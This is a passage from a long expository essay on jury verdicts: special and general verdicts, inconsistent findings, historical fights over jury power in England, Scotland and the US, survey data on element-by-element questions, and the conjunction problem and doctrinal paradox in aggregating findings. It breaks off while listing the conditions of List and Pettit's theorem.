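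Judge Jerome Frank quoted Sunderland at length in *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1948). A worker had won $30,000 from the railroad after it sent him to work where it had not cleared the snow and ice, and the railroad complained that the trial judge had refused its request for a special verdict. Frank thought special verdicts were usually better, but he ruled against the railroad because Rule 49 leaves the choice to the trial judge, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever."

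Frank objected chiefly to jury instructions. A general verdict presupposes that jurors have understood the law, but judges often have to state it so finely that many lawyers cannot follow. If the judge gets a detail wrong, an appeal court may order a new trial, where a new jury hears a corrected version that it does not understand either. A litigant without much money may accept a poor settlement to avoid a retrial. With a special verdict, the judge can leave out most of the law, so there is less to get wrong. This advantage shrinks if jurors must answer "Was the driver negligent?", because the judge then has to explain what negligence means in law.

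Sunderland and Frank also expected better findings, because specific questions make jurors consider each issue. Another judge, George Rossman, had written that, according to people who interviewed jurors after scores of trials, juries often did not discuss the central issues at all. His account is secondhand and gives no figures. Frank also expected prejudice to have less effect, since jurors who do not know which side an answer favors cannot easily slant it. And a juror who would go along with an overgenerous general verdict might hesitate to sign a specific statement that he believes is false. Frank offered no measurements to support these claims, and researchers only later began to test such claims with experiments.

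Frank acknowledged that in a simple case jurors can foresee which answers will make the side they favor win. He also took seriously the objection that a decision is a single response to everything heard at trial, including impressions the decision-maker can't put into words, so splitting it into fact and law is artificial. This objection is especially strong for carelessness, because a juror may be sure that the driving was careless without being able to say whether the speed, the rain or the late braking made it so. Frank thought special verdicts were clearly better than general ones even if this objection had some merit.

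### Missing answers and contradictory ones

Splitting a verdict into questions allows mistakes that a general verdict cannot contain, or at least cannot reveal. The simplest is leaving out a question. If nobody notices that the cyclist's form lacks question 4, on causation, a party who does not demand it before the jurors retire loses the right under Rule 49 to have a jury decide it. The judge may then decide it instead, and if the judge makes no finding, the law treats the judge as having found whatever the judgment requires. The driver could therefore be held liable even though nobody actually decided causation.

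The rule is odd, but without it a missing finding could undo the whole trial. Texas introduced a version in 1897, and Wisconsin followed ten years later. Lipscomb considered it the most important improvement in the modern special verdict. Issues can also go undecided when jurors follow an instruction on the form to skip them. In the Ninth Circuit's *Watkins v. City of San Diego* (2002), the jurors found that the defendants had not caused the plaintiff's injury, so under the form's instructions they could not answer the later questions.

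Contradictory answers cause more trouble. In a case about a rafting accident, jurors wrote that the tour company had not been negligent, then assigned it 10 percent of the negligence toward one passenger and 5 percent toward another. The trial judge tried to reconcile the answers by treating such small shares as consistent with no negligence, but the appeal court ordered a new trial. Jurors could easily contradict themselves in the same way on questions 3 and 6 of the cyclist's form if they missed the instruction to stop.

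Federal judges must reconcile a jury's findings if a fair reading allows it, because the Constitution protects the right to have a jury decide the facts in most civil cases. The Las Vegas case shows how far this duty can extend. Latonia Lister, the city's first African-American female firefighter, sued over an incident in which a captain who was feeding steak to a dog called out, "Here, girl. Here, Latonia." The jurors found the incident offensive and severe or pervasive, but not motivated by race or gender. They found no discrimination and no retaliation, yet awarded her $150,000 on a line of the verdict form that applied only if the city had violated Title VII.

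The trial judge asked each juror to confirm the findings of no discrimination and no retaliation, but did not ask about the money. The judge then sent the jurors home and struck out the award. Brown upheld this because jurors could find that the treatment wasn't discrimination and still want to compensate Lister for its offensiveness. Brown also held that a judge may send an inconsistent form back to the jurors but doesn't have to. In a case against Starbucks a few months earlier, the Ninth Circuit (2025) had approved a trial judge's decision to return the entire form to the jury.

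Another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, refused to repair a very similar verdict. Stacie Culp, a server at a golf club restaurant in Colorado, claimed sexual harassment and retaliation. The jurors rejected both claims, but then found that the club had violated her rights with malice or reckless indifference and awarded her $125,000 in punitive damages. Judge Hartz (2025), in *Culp v. Remington of Montrose Golf Club, LLC*, held that the answers could not both be true. He ordered a new trial because, in his view, choosing one answer would mean inventing a verdict that the jury had not returned.

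Hartz also saw a real possibility that the jurors thought they were following instructions. A note above the question about malice told them to answer it only if they had upheld one of the two claims. But the note after the retaliation question told them to skip straight to the question about malice if they answered no. What the jurors wrote in the two cases does not seem very different, but only the judge in Las Vegas questioned the jurors before letting them go.

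Such verdicts can be expensive. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that in 2023 a Texas jury cleared Omni Hotels of violating two employment laws but still awarded the plaintiff $100,000 for suffering and another $25 million. An appeal court threw out the verdict, and a second jury found no discrimination, nearly eight years into the litigation. The jurors in these cases may have misread their forms, or they may have wanted to give the plaintiff something regardless of their findings. A general verdict of "$150,000 for Lister" would have hidden the inconsistency and might well have survived.

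### Who writes the questions, and what jurors know

WilmerHale, a large law firm, advises trial lawyers in *Choosing the Right Verdict Form* that thinking about the verdict form early improves their chances of shaping the outcome. In the California Court of Appeal's *Rodriguez v. Parivar, Inc*, the employer's appeal depended mainly on the wording of one special verdict question. A restaurant manager had won $38,356.75 in unpaid overtime, by nine jurors to three, and $932,842.63 in legal fees and costs.

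Removing words like "negligent" from a verdict form doesn't make it neutral. The cyclist's lawyer would like the jurors to answer "Was the van exceeding the speed limit?", while the driver's lawyer would prefer "Was the van going much faster than the surrounding traffic?" Neither question contains a legal term, but the same jurors could truthfully answer yes to the first, which helps the cyclist, and no to the second, which helps the driver.

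Texas went further than any other state in separating facts from conclusions. From 1913 its judges had to use special verdicts on request in nearly all civil cases. Lipscomb thought the system close to perfect in theory, but in practice it caused confusion because lawyers kept adding questions. By 1932 a Texas judge was complaining that juries faced so many issues that they needed a "Philadelphia lawyer" among their members to get through them. Texas has since largely returned the conclusions to the jury. Its rules now require judges to use broad questions whenever feasible, and the standard question for a road accident is whether the negligence, if any, of each person named caused the occurrence.

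Courts also disagree about whether to tell jurors the legal effect of their answers. Frank's argument favors not telling them, since jurors who know the consequences can choose answers that produce the result they want. Texas still forbids the judge to advise them directly. The argument for telling them is that they will guess anyway. Massachusetts jurors who don't know that a cyclist more than 50 percent at fault recovers nothing may assign the cyclist 55 percent of the fault, believing the cyclist will still get 45 percent of the money. Idaho's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Seppi v. Betty* (1978) and held that judges should generally explain the effect of the percentages.

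It is also hard to keep jurors from learning the effect of their answers, because they can often work it out from the layout of the form. From "If no, stop here," they can infer that a no ends the claim. On Lister's form, a yes to discrimination or retaliation led to a section headed "Damages," so it was obvious which answers were needed before jurors could award money. Secrecy works best when jurors have many technical questions and no idea how they fit together, but that is also when they are most likely to contradict themselves. When a question has a hidden cutoff, like the cyclist's percentage, explaining the effect seems better, because even jurors who are trying to be fair can reach a result they didn't intend if they don't know about the cutoff.

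### Spain's numbered propositions

A 1995 law brought juries back to Spain for certain crimes, including homicide. Jurors there answer a list of factual questions and must also give reasons, which American jurors never have to give. Nine jurors decide without the judge. At the end of the trial, the judge lists the disputed facts as numbered propositions, separating those that favor the accused from those that don't, and the lawyers can object before the jurors receive the list. Seven jurors must agree before an unfavorable proposition counts as proved, but five are enough for a favorable one. The jurors may refine the wording as long as they don't make the accusation more serious.

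The jurors then vote on whether the accused is guilty of the criminal act, so they are not confined to the facts either. They also write a short explanation of the evidence that persuaded them. The judge decides the exact offense and the sentence, and writes a reasoned judgment based on the jurors' record. The judge can send back a defective or contradictory record.

Two murder cases show why the requirement to give reasons is controversial and why it is useful. In 1997 a jury in San Sebastián acquitted Mikel Otegi, who had shot dead two Basque police officers, after accepting that he had not been in control of himself. Higher courts ordered a new trial because the jurors had not adequately explained their verdict, but by then he had fled. An English or American court could not have overturned a jury's acquittal on that ground. In 2001 a jury convicted Dolores Vázquez of killing a teenager,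 Rocío Wanninkhof, on circumstantial evidence. The regional high court annulled the conviction the next year, again because the jury's reasons were inadequate. Before she could be retried, DNA evidence led the police to another man, whom a later jury convicted.

Vázquez's case is a strong argument for making jurors explain their findings, since the appeal judges saw that the jurors' explanation was inadequate before anyone knew she was innocent. But those jurors had also worked through a list of factual propositions, which did not prevent the mistake. Spanish courts have also disagreed about how much explanation to expect from people with no legal training. Some judges have accepted a list of the evidence the jurors believed, while others have required them to explain why they believed it.

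## Why criminal juries kept the power to apply the law

In the eighteenth century, English judges allowed jurors to decide only the facts in trials for one politically sensitive crime, and Scottish judges did the same for serious crimes generally. Both practices broke down after defense lawyers urged jurors to decide guilt for themselves.

### The Dean of St Asaph and Fox's Libel Act

Seditious libel was the English crime of publishing something that tended to bring the government into contempt. Truth was no defense. Judges told jurors to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and whether the words meant what the prosecution claimed, for example whether a name with missing letters referred to the king. The judges held that whether the words were seditious was a question of law, which they could answer by reading the document. Yet they expected jurors who answered yes to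 both questions to return a general verdict of guilty, so jurors convicted people without considering whether the publication was criminal.

William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph in Wales, had a pamphlet by his brother-in-law reprinted, in which a gentleman explains to a farmer why ordinary people should have a say in government. At Shipley's trial in 1784, Justice Buller gave the usual instruction. The jurors returned a verdict of "guilty of publishing only." Buller wanted the last word removed, but the Dean's lawyer, Thomas Erskine, insisted on keeping it, even when Buller ordered him to sit down. The jurors finally agreed to say that the Dean was guilty of publishing, but that they made no finding on whether the pamphlet was a libel.

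Erskine asked for a new trial, and Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, refused. Mansfield argued mainly for uniformity. If jurors decided what counted as libel, he said, the law would be whatever any twelve people happened to think. The judges later released the Dean anyway because they found the written charge defective, which left the rule in place.

Parliament changed the law eight years later. Under Fox's Libel Act of 1792, jurors could give a general verdict on the whole charge, and judges could no longer direct them to convict merely because the prosecution had proved publication and meaning. Judges could still advise jurors on the law, and jurors could still choose to return a special verdict. The Act thus gave juries the same power in libel cases as in other criminal cases. Juries still sometimes convicted critics of the government. In December 1792 a London jury convicted Thomas Paine,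 who had fled to France, for the second part of *Rights of Man*. The jurors gave their verdict without waiting for the prosecutor to answer Erskine's speech for the defense.

### "Proven" and "not proven" in Scotland

Scottish judges had gone further. *Proven and not proven* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Scottish juries lost the general verdict in the late seventeenth century, after they refused to convict people under laws they considered oppressive. Jurors could then only say whether each factual allegation was "proven" or "not proven," and judges decided guilt from their answers. The judges also ruled before the trial on whether the alleged facts, if proved, would deserve the punishment, so jurors often knew what a "proven" answer would mean for the accused.

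In 1728 James Carnegie of Finhaven went on trial for killing the Earl of Strathmore. After a day of heavy drinking in Forfar, another man had pushed Carnegie into a gutter. Carnegie climbed out, drew his sword and ran at him, but the earl got in the way and was fatally wounded. Hardly anyone disputed this account, and the judges had already ruled that these facts would justify a death sentence. Carnegie's lawyer, Robert Dundas, told the jurors that they had an older right to decide guilt as well as fact. A majority found Carnegie not guilty.

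Scottish juries kept the general verdict after that, but "not proven" survived as a second form of acquittal, with the same legal effect as "not guilty." Critics objected that it left acquitted people under suspicion and that juries used it disproportionately in rape and murder trials. In September 2025 the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it, and the change took effect for new trials on January 1, 2026. At least 10 of the 15 jurors must now vote to convict, up from 8.

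Before the abolition, many Scottish lawyers favored bringing back "proven" and letting juries choose only between that and "not proven," believing this would direct jurors to the evidence. Curley and colleagues tested the idea by showing 227 people a 53-minute film of a staged murder trial and varying the verdicts they could give.

| Verdicts available | Convicted | Acquitted | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
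| Guilty, not guilty | 46 | 32 | 59% |
| Guilty, not guilty, not proven | 28 | 51 | 35% |
| Proven, not proven | 20 | 50 | 29% |

Wording alone seems to matter a good deal, since the first and last groups both had two options and the same evidence. The direction of the effect is a little surprising, because Scottish judges had originally imposed the narrower verdicts to get more convictions. But the participants did not deliberate together, and no judge would impose a death sentence after a "proven" verdict. When asked which label they preferred for a conviction, 163 participants chose "guilty" and 64 chose "proven." Curley and colleagues suggest that jurors may want to judge the accused as well as the evidence.

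### What American juries must decide

Juries in the American colonies used general verdicts to resist the Crown, and after independence some lawyers argued that jurors had a right to decide the law. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Sparf v. United States* (1895). Two sailors were tried for murdering a ship's officer, and the judge told the jurors that no evidence would support the lesser crime of manslaughter. When a juror asked about this, the judge conceded that they had the "physical power" to return that verdict but said they should take the law from the court. The Supreme Court approved the instruction.

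*Sparf* left jurors with the job of applying the law. Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story firmly denied that jurors could decide the law as they pleased, but he admitted in 1835 that a general verdict is "necessarily compounded of law and fact," as Curci points out in *Twelve Angrier Men*.

A century after *Sparf*, in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Court held that the Constitution requires criminal juries to apply the law to the facts. Prosecutors had charged Michael Gaudin with making false statements on federal mortgage documents. The crime required that the statements be "material," meaning that they tended to influence the agency's decision. The trial judge had told the jurors that the statements were material. Justice Scalia's opinion for a unanimous Court divided materiality into three questions: what the defendant said, what decision the agency was making, and whether the statement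 was material to that decision. The first two are questions of fact. The third requires applying a legal standard to the facts, and the government argued that a judge could therefore decide it.

The Court disagreed because a criminal defendant is entitled to have the jury decide every element of the crime, including applying the law to the facts and drawing the final conclusion of guilt or innocence. So American judges cannot take a mixed question about an element of a crime away from the jury by calling it a question of law. Judges still define "material," but jurors decide whether the defendant's statement fits the definition. A verdict like the one in *Dudley and Stephens*, in which the jurors reported the facts and the judges pronounced guilt, is almost unknown in American criminal courts today.

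### A power that judges don't mention

*Gaudin* protects jurors' power to apply the law but gives them no right to disregard it. In practice they can still disregard it through jury nullification, which means acquitting someone because they think conviction would be unjust, even though they believe the charge is proved. They can do this because they need not explain a general verdict, and because the Constitution forbids the government to retry someone for the same offense after an acquittal. No court can overturn a jury's acquittal for going against the evidence, although a judge can throw out a conviction that the evidence cannot support.

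Courts mostly describe nullification as a power, not a right, and they discourage it. Nearly all American judges refuse to tell jurors about it. They can stop lawyers from arguing for it and remove a juror who is clearly refusing to follow the law. Yet many of the same courts refuse to ask criminal juries detailed questions because having to answer them might make nullification harder.

The leading case is *United States v. Spock* (1969). The government had charged the pediatrician Benjamin Spock and four other men with conspiring to encourage resistance to the Vietnam War draft. The trial judge gave the jurors ten yes-or-no questions in addition to the general verdict. *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (Nepveu, 2003) reports that the judge did this on his own initiative and over the defendants' objections. The jurors convicted four of the five men.

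The federal appeals court in Boston overturned the convictions. It ordered the acquittal of Spock and one other man for lack of evidence, and a new trial for the remaining two because of the questions. The court reasoned that there is no easier way to reach a guilty verdict, "and perhaps force" one, than to go step by step. A juror who thinks the war is wrong and the defendants are decent men may still have to admit that they made an agreement, knew what they were doing, and meant to encourage draft resistance. After honestly answering yes three times, she would find it awkward to write "not guilty," although she might have refused to convict if the judge had asked only for a verdict. The court thought that jurors, as "the conscience of the community," must be free to consider more than logic.

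The facts of *Spock* do not fully fit this argument. The judge told the jurors to reach their general verdict before answering the questions, and the questions closely followed the formal charge. One asked whether the defendants had "unlawfully, knowingly and wilfully conspired" to counsel resistance, which is nearly the whole crime. Nepveu infers that the court was willing to give up some accuracy to preserve even the possibility of nullification. Jurors might still have read the questions before they voted, and a juror who knows she will have to explain her verdict may vote differently.

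Even after *Spock*, juries in criminal trials often answer written questions about facts that affect the sentence, such as drug quantity or the use of a gun, and some judges use written questions for complicated racketeering charges. But judges seldom ask jurors to go through the elements of an ordinary crime one at a time.

### What a general verdict can hide

Avani Mehta Sood, a law professor with a doctorate in psychology, thinks courts have worried about the wrong danger. A general verdict can hide an acquittal against the evidence, but it can equally hide a conviction without enough evidence. Her 2021 paper *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* sets out three ways this might happen.

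Jurors might convict without finding every element of the crime. In Sood's earlier experiments on criminal attempt, the prosecution had to prove both that the defendant intended the crime and that he had gone far enough toward committing it. Some mock jurors convicted on one element alone, and their written comments showed that they had treated the two as alternatives.

Jurors may also misunderstand the law, which weakens the argument from nullification too, since they can't deliberately reject a rule they haven't understood. Finally, they may be biased by something irrelevant, such as the defendant's race, and a guilty verdict without reasons gives an appeal court almost no way to detect this.

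Sood also describes a trial for severe child neglect in which the foreman was a law professor and former prosecutor. Most of the jurors at first wanted to convict the defendant of a felony that carried up to life in prison. The foreman took them through the elements of the crime one by one, and they concluded that the evidence supported only a lesser felony. This is one person's recollection of one case, but it shows that step-by-step reasoning can help a defendant.

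Civil trial lawyers would not find that strange. They commonly believe detailed questions favor defendants, because the plaintiff needs a yes to every question and the defendant needs only one no. This belief is compatible with *Spock*, because questions about each element push jurors toward whatever result the law and evidence support. That hurts a sympathetic defendant whose guilt is clear and helps an unsympathetic one whose guilt is not. Which group is larger matters a great deal, and researchers generally think deliberate nullification is rare.

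Refusing to give the jury written questions is supposed to protect defendants, but it can help the government when the defendant wants them. In *United States v. Sababu*, which Curci discusses, the defendant asked for them and the court refused, on the ground that juries must be free from judicial control.

### Who wants written questions

In *Reaching a Verdict*, Sood (2023) surveyed 1,622 people between April 2019 and August 2020 to see whether people who work in criminal courts, or might serve in them, share the courts' view. Unlike a facts-only special verdict, Sood's "special verdict" would have jurors say whether the prosecution had proved each element beyond reasonable doubt and then find the defendant guilty or not guilty in line with their answers. Respondents rated this format and the ordinary general verdict from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and predicted how switching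 to the special verdict would affect outcomes.

| Group | People | Support for element questions | Support for general verdict | Expect more acquittals | Expect more convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | 259 | 2.20 | 4.44 | 54% | 8% |
| Judges | 293 | 2.88 | 3.88 | 43% | 5% |
| Criminal law professors | 122 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 51% | 19% |
| Civil litigators | 71 | 3.46 | 3.04 | 68% | 5% |
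| Civil law professors | 90 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 54% | 11% |
| Citizens eligible for jury duty | 136 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 68% | 13% |
| Criminal science experts | 114 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 66% | 2% |
| Private defense lawyers | 260 | 3.80 | 2.91 | 66% | 8% |
| Public defenders | 214 | 3.88 | 2.78 | 65% | 9% |
| Law students | 63 | 4.06 | 2.48 | 84% | 7% |

Seven of the ten groups favored the element questions on average. Only prosecutors clearly opposed them, while judges and criminal law professors were close to neutral. Judges' views depended partly on their earlier careers. Those who had worked only as prosecutors opposed the questions, and those who had worked only as defense lawyers supported them.

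In every group, far more people expected extra acquittals than extra convictions, although a slim majority of judges expected no effect. The prediction in *Spock* was that convictions would increase. Prosecutors and defense lawyers disagree about whether the change is desirable but largely agree about whom it would help, which makes their prediction more credible than if it came from only one side.

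The groups disagreed more about jurors' reasoning. Among all respondents, 65 percent thought the questions would help jurors understand the law, compared with 53 percent of judges and only 22 percent of prosecutors. Another 37 percent of prosecutors thought the questions would hinder understanding. Forty percent of all respondents expected the questions to reduce bias, and 53 percent expected no effect. Law students were the most hopeful about bias, at 72 percent, compared with 28 percent of judges and 14 percent of prosecutors.

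The survey partly supported the courts' worry about nullification. About 42 percent of respondents thought the questions would reduce nullifying acquittals, but 50 percent thought they would reduce unproved convictions. People who approved of nullification were more likely to favor the questions, which Sood's analysis attributed to their concern about unproved convictions. Public defenders, the group most supportive of nullification, still wanted the questions.

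The survey recorded only opinions. Respondents volunteered rather than being sampled at random, and the ordinary citizens came from an online platform for paid tasks. About 85 percent of the criminal litigators had rarely or never seen such a verdict in a criminal case, so most of them were guessing, though from relevant experience. Sood has since turned to experiments on the same question. Still, the survey undermines the courts' claim to be protecting defendants, since the lawyers who represent defendants mostly don't want the protection.

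### Mercy and the check on the state

The jury's freedom to apply the law allows mercy in individual cases and provides a check on the state, though courts usually defend these as one thing. Carnegie's jurors apparently accepted the law of murder, but they seem to have thought that a humiliated man who had killed the wrong person in a drunken rage should not hang. In the Dean's case, the government was prosecuting political argument, and an acquittal would have shown ministers that they could not count on ordinary people to help punish it.

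Other officials can also show mercy. The Crown spared Dudley and Stephens after the judges had condemned them, and a judge today can often pass a light sentence. Some courts still want jurors to have this power, even over very narrow questions. Nepveu describes *Seay v. State*, a case about an Indiana law that allows much longer sentences for "habitual offenders." Indiana's highest court held that jurors could refuse to apply that label even when nobody disputed the defendant's earlier felonies.

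A check on the state is harder to replace, because the officials who might take over the jury's role are among those it checks. Curci argues that the need for this check has shrunk now that voters choose legislators and judges no longer serve at the king's pleasure. The need may be smaller, but it has not disappeared, since the government that prosecuted Spock was also elected.

Written questions might also affect jurors who acquit as a political protest differently from those who acquit out of pity. Sood asked respondents to choose between a rigid form, where the answers dictate the verdict, and a flexible one, where jurors could find every element proved and still acquit. Overall, 62 percent preferred the rigid form, but ordinary citizens split evenly. The flexible form would keep the power to acquit but make jurors use it openly. This could help jurors who are protesting, since a plain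 "not guilty" may only mean that the evidence was weak. Jurors who pity a defendant might find it harder to put in writing that he did it.

Neither form would stop jurors from acquitting for bad reasons. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi deliberated for about an hour before acquitting two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men described the killing to a magazine a few months later, knowing the state could not try them for the murder again.

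## How separate findings combine into a verdict

Written questions can change who wins even if they don't change what any juror thinks. Somebody has to combine the answers into a result, and different ways of combining the same honest answers can favor different sides. Arguments about written questions mostly concern their effect on jurors' thinking.

### Two findings at 70 percent

Suppose the van driver says that he was doing 29 mph, not 38, and that the cyclist cracked a rib in a fall the week before, not in the collision. One juror has already decided that 38 mph would have been careless. She thinks it 70 percent likely that the van was going that fast and 70 percent likely that the collision cracked the rib. If the two points are independent, meaning that learning the truth about one would not change her estimate of the other, she can multiply the probabilities to get the chance of each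 combination.

| | Collision cracked the rib | Earlier fall cracked the rib |
|---|---|---|
| Van at 38 mph | 49% | 21% |
| Van at 29 mph | 21% | 9% |

The cyclist's claim is true only in the top left cell, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the juror answers a separate question on each point, she says yes to both because each is more likely than not, and the judge rules for the cyclist. If she considers the claim as a whole, she should decide for the driver, because there is a 51 percent chance that at least one part of it is false.

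Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and it gets worse as the number of elements grows. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, calculate that three independent elements, each 60 percent likely, have a joint probability of 21.6 percent. For ten independent facts, each 80 percent likely, the joint probability is less than 11 percent. In a criminal trial, if "beyond reasonable doubt" meant 90 percent, three independent elements that each barely met the standard would have only a 73 percent chance of all being true.

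These figures exaggerate the problem because the elements of a claim are seldom independent. The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. A van at 38 mph is more likely to crack a rib than one at 29. Suppose the juror thinks the collision is 85 percent likely to have caused the cracked rib if the van was going 38, and 35 percent likely if it was going 29. She is still 70 percent sure overall that the collision caused the injury. But with a 70 percent chance that the van was going 38, the probability of the whole claim is now 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5 percent, and the cyclist should win on either approach.

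Two findings at 70 percent can have a joint probability anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, depending on how likely they are to be false together. Schwartz and Sober think the elements of a claim usually support each other, since a plaintiff tells a connected story and courts exclude irrelevant facts. Some elements hardly lower the joint probability. Duty is one example, because anyone who breached a duty of care must have had one. Dependence can also hurt the plaintiff. Heavy rain makes driving at 38 mph more careless, but it also makes it more likely that a careful driver would have hit the cyclist anyway.

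### What the standard of proof applies to

One response is to apply the standard of proof to each element and let jurors drop their remaining doubts after each finding, which is the usual practice according to Clermont's *Death of Paradox* (2013). This is easy to follow, but the result depends on how finely the claim is divided. A juror who treats the speed and the rib as independent points would answer no to "Did careless driving crack the cyclist's rib?" but yes to each point separately. If the points were decided separately in a hundred such cases, the plaintiffs would win all of them, although only about 49 would deserve to.

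Schwartz and Sober argue instead that a plaintiff must prove every element to win, but that doing so may not be enough. A claim can't be more probable than its least probable part, so jurors can reject it as soon as one element falls below 50 percent. If every element is above 50 percent, they must still consider whether the whole claim is more likely than not. Schwartz and Sober read the official jury instructions they could find online and concluded that most are compatible with this approach. Only 11 of 47 jurisdictions in civil cases, and 15 of 45 in criminal cases, told jurors to find for the plaintiff or prosecutor once each element was proved. These counts depend partly on whether "every element" means each one separately or all of them together, which is often unclear.

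Jurors left to themselves tend to compare whole stories about what happened, which reduces the problem. Special verdicts bring it back, because jurors answer separate questions and nobody asks them about the whole claim. The judge can't fix this by multiplying probabilities, since a yes could mean 55 percent or 95 percent and doesn't show how the findings depend on each other. Justice Rushing discussed this criticism of special verdicts in a footnote in *Ryan v. Crown Castle NG Networks Inc* (2016), a California appeal about stock options.

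Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who also deny that fact and law differ in kind, would make the comparison of stories the standard of proof. Under their theory, relative plausibility, jurors in a civil case decide for whichever side better explains the evidence, rather than measuring the plaintiff's claim against a fixed threshold. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025) criticizes the theory but concedes that it has a fair amount of support among American law professors. Some official jury instructions also fit the theory. Arizona's require the evidence for the party with the burden of proof to outweigh the opposing evidence, though Schwartz and Sober found such comparative wording in fewer than 40 percent of the jurisdictions they surveyed.

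Whether the conjunction problem affects the theory depends on what counts as the driver's explanation. If the driver must defend one complete story, in which the van was going 29 and the rib was already cracked, its probability is 9 percent, far below the 49 percent for the cyclist's story, and the cyclist wins. If the driver may argue that at least one of the cyclist's two points is false, without saying which, that explanation has a probability of 51 percent and the driver wins. Allen and Pardo would object to putting numbers on plausibility at all. But Pardo accepts that an "either-or" explanation can be the best one available, and once jurors may consider every such alternative, the comparison comes close to the ordinary test of more than 50 percent. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* concludes that the conjunction problem affects relative plausibility as well as theories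 based on probability, but doesn't seriously threaten accuracy under either.

Nobody knows how often the problem changes a verdict. Schwartz and Sober know of no study showing that juries reward undeserving plaintiffs in this way. Raphael (2017), a California appeal judge, points out in *The Special Verdict Paradox* that jurors never state their probabilities, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the problem affected a verdict. In principle, it seems best to apply the standard to the whole claim, because the cyclist deserves compensation only if all the elements are true. But somebody then has to judge the claim as a whole, and a judge who receives only separate answers cannot do that.

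### A majority for each element but not for the claim

The conjunction problem arises from a single juror's doubts. When several people decide together, combining their answers can cause a problem even if each of them is certain. Suppose a tenant slips on an icy path and sues the landlord. The landlord had a duty to clear the path only if he had promised to. Three jurors decide by majority vote. Juror A thinks the landlord promised and then left the ice too long. Juror B thinks he promised and cleared the path in reasonable time. Juror C thinks he made no promise, but left the ice longer than such a promise would have allowed.

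| | Duty? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror B | Yes | No | No |
| Juror C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Their example in *The Many as One* (2004) has the same structure: three judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it.

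Under *premise-based* voting, the jurors vote on each element and those votes determine the result, so the landlord is liable. Under *conclusion-based* voting, each juror decides whether the landlord is liable and the group counts only those decisions, so he wins two to one. A special verdict works like the first method and a general verdict like the second.

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that when a plaintiff has to prove every element, any claim that succeeds under conclusion-based voting also succeeds under premise-based voting, while some claims succeed only under premise-based voting. As far as vote counting goes, voting on each element separately can therefore only help the plaintiff. Separate votes can also hurt a defendant who has two alternative defenses. One juror might accept only the first defense, another only the second, and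 a third neither. Two of the three then think the defendant should win, yet each defense fails by two votes to one.

Kornhauser and Sager admitted that they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed in such cases. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they suggested that appeal judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. This would at least make the choice deliberate. But judges who know how the votes stand also know which method produces the result they favor. If B and C were judges who wanted the landlord to win, they could outvote A on the method as well.

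### Whether the same jurors must agree

The paradox cannot occur if a jury must be unanimous, because jurors who all accept every element also accept the claim. Federal civil juries must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, and Raphael reports that about half the states have the same rule. The other states must decide whether the same jurors must support every answer.

In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case, and since 1982 they need not be the same nine for each question. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5022. Introduction to General Verdict Form* (2025) gives an example in which jurors 10 to 12 reject one element of the claim and juror 1 rejects another. The plaintiff wins a special verdict by votes of 9–3 and 11–1, although only eight jurors accept the whole claim. With a general verdict, the jury would split 8–4 and neither side would have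 the nine votes it needs. The Council calls this the "paradox of shifting majorities." To make it less likely, judges tell jurors returning a general verdict to vote on each element separately too. The two forms then agree more often, because a plaintiff can win under either one when only eight jurors accept the whole claim.

The gap can be much larger. Raphael shows that if a claim has four elements, and a different group of three jurors on a twelve-person jury rejects each one, every element gets nine votes even though no juror thinks the defendant is liable.

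The Supreme Court of Ohio, in *Hild v. Samaritan Health Partners* (2024), chose the opposite rule for negligence cases in which jurors answer separate questions. Scott Boldman died after an emergency appendectomy, and his estate blamed the nurse who gave the anesthetic. Six of the eight jurors, the minimum for a verdict, found her negligent. The trial judge let only those six vote on whether her negligence caused the death, and they answered no. An appeal court ordered a new trial, ruling that the other two jurors should have voted too.

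Ohio's highest court reversed that decision by five votes to two. The majority thought it illogical for a juror who had found no breach of duty to vote on causation, and held that the same six jurors must agree on every element. Jurors who vote no on one element may still discuss the others. Justice Brunner dissented, arguing that a juror can believe without contradiction that someone caused an injury but was not negligent.

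Brunner was right about the logic, since the two disputed answers are not contradictory. But under the majority's rule, the defendant has to pay only if at least six jurors believe the whole claim. The form required six jurors to agree on the causation answer, so two extra votes probably could not have changed it. The court did not rule on whether the error, if there was one, had affected the outcome.

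Other states also differ on whether the same jurors must agree on every answer. Wisconsin's *Rule 805.09. Juries of fewer than 12; five-sixths verdict* requires the same five-sixths of jurors to agree on every question needed for a claim. The rule published by Washington Courts lets any ten jurors decide each answer, and the model instruction from New Jersey Courts allows a different five out of six to agree on each one. Even judges can lose track of the local rule, as the California trial judge did in *Ryan* by telling a juror that it was "perfect" to skip a question after voting no on the previous one. The judge only later realized that every juror was entitled to vote on every question.

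### List and Pettit's theorem

Requiring more votes, or changing how the votes are counted, might seem likely to solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can always solve it while meeting certain modest conditions. They consider a group of at least two people who judge several connected statements, including "P," "Q," "P and Q" and "not both P and Q." In the landlord's case, P is duty and Q is breach. Each person's judgments are rational in three ways:

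- they are complete, so the person accepts either each statement or its opposite;
- they are consistent, so the person never accepts both a statement and its opposite;
- they are deductively closed, so the person accepts whatever follows from the statements she already accepts.

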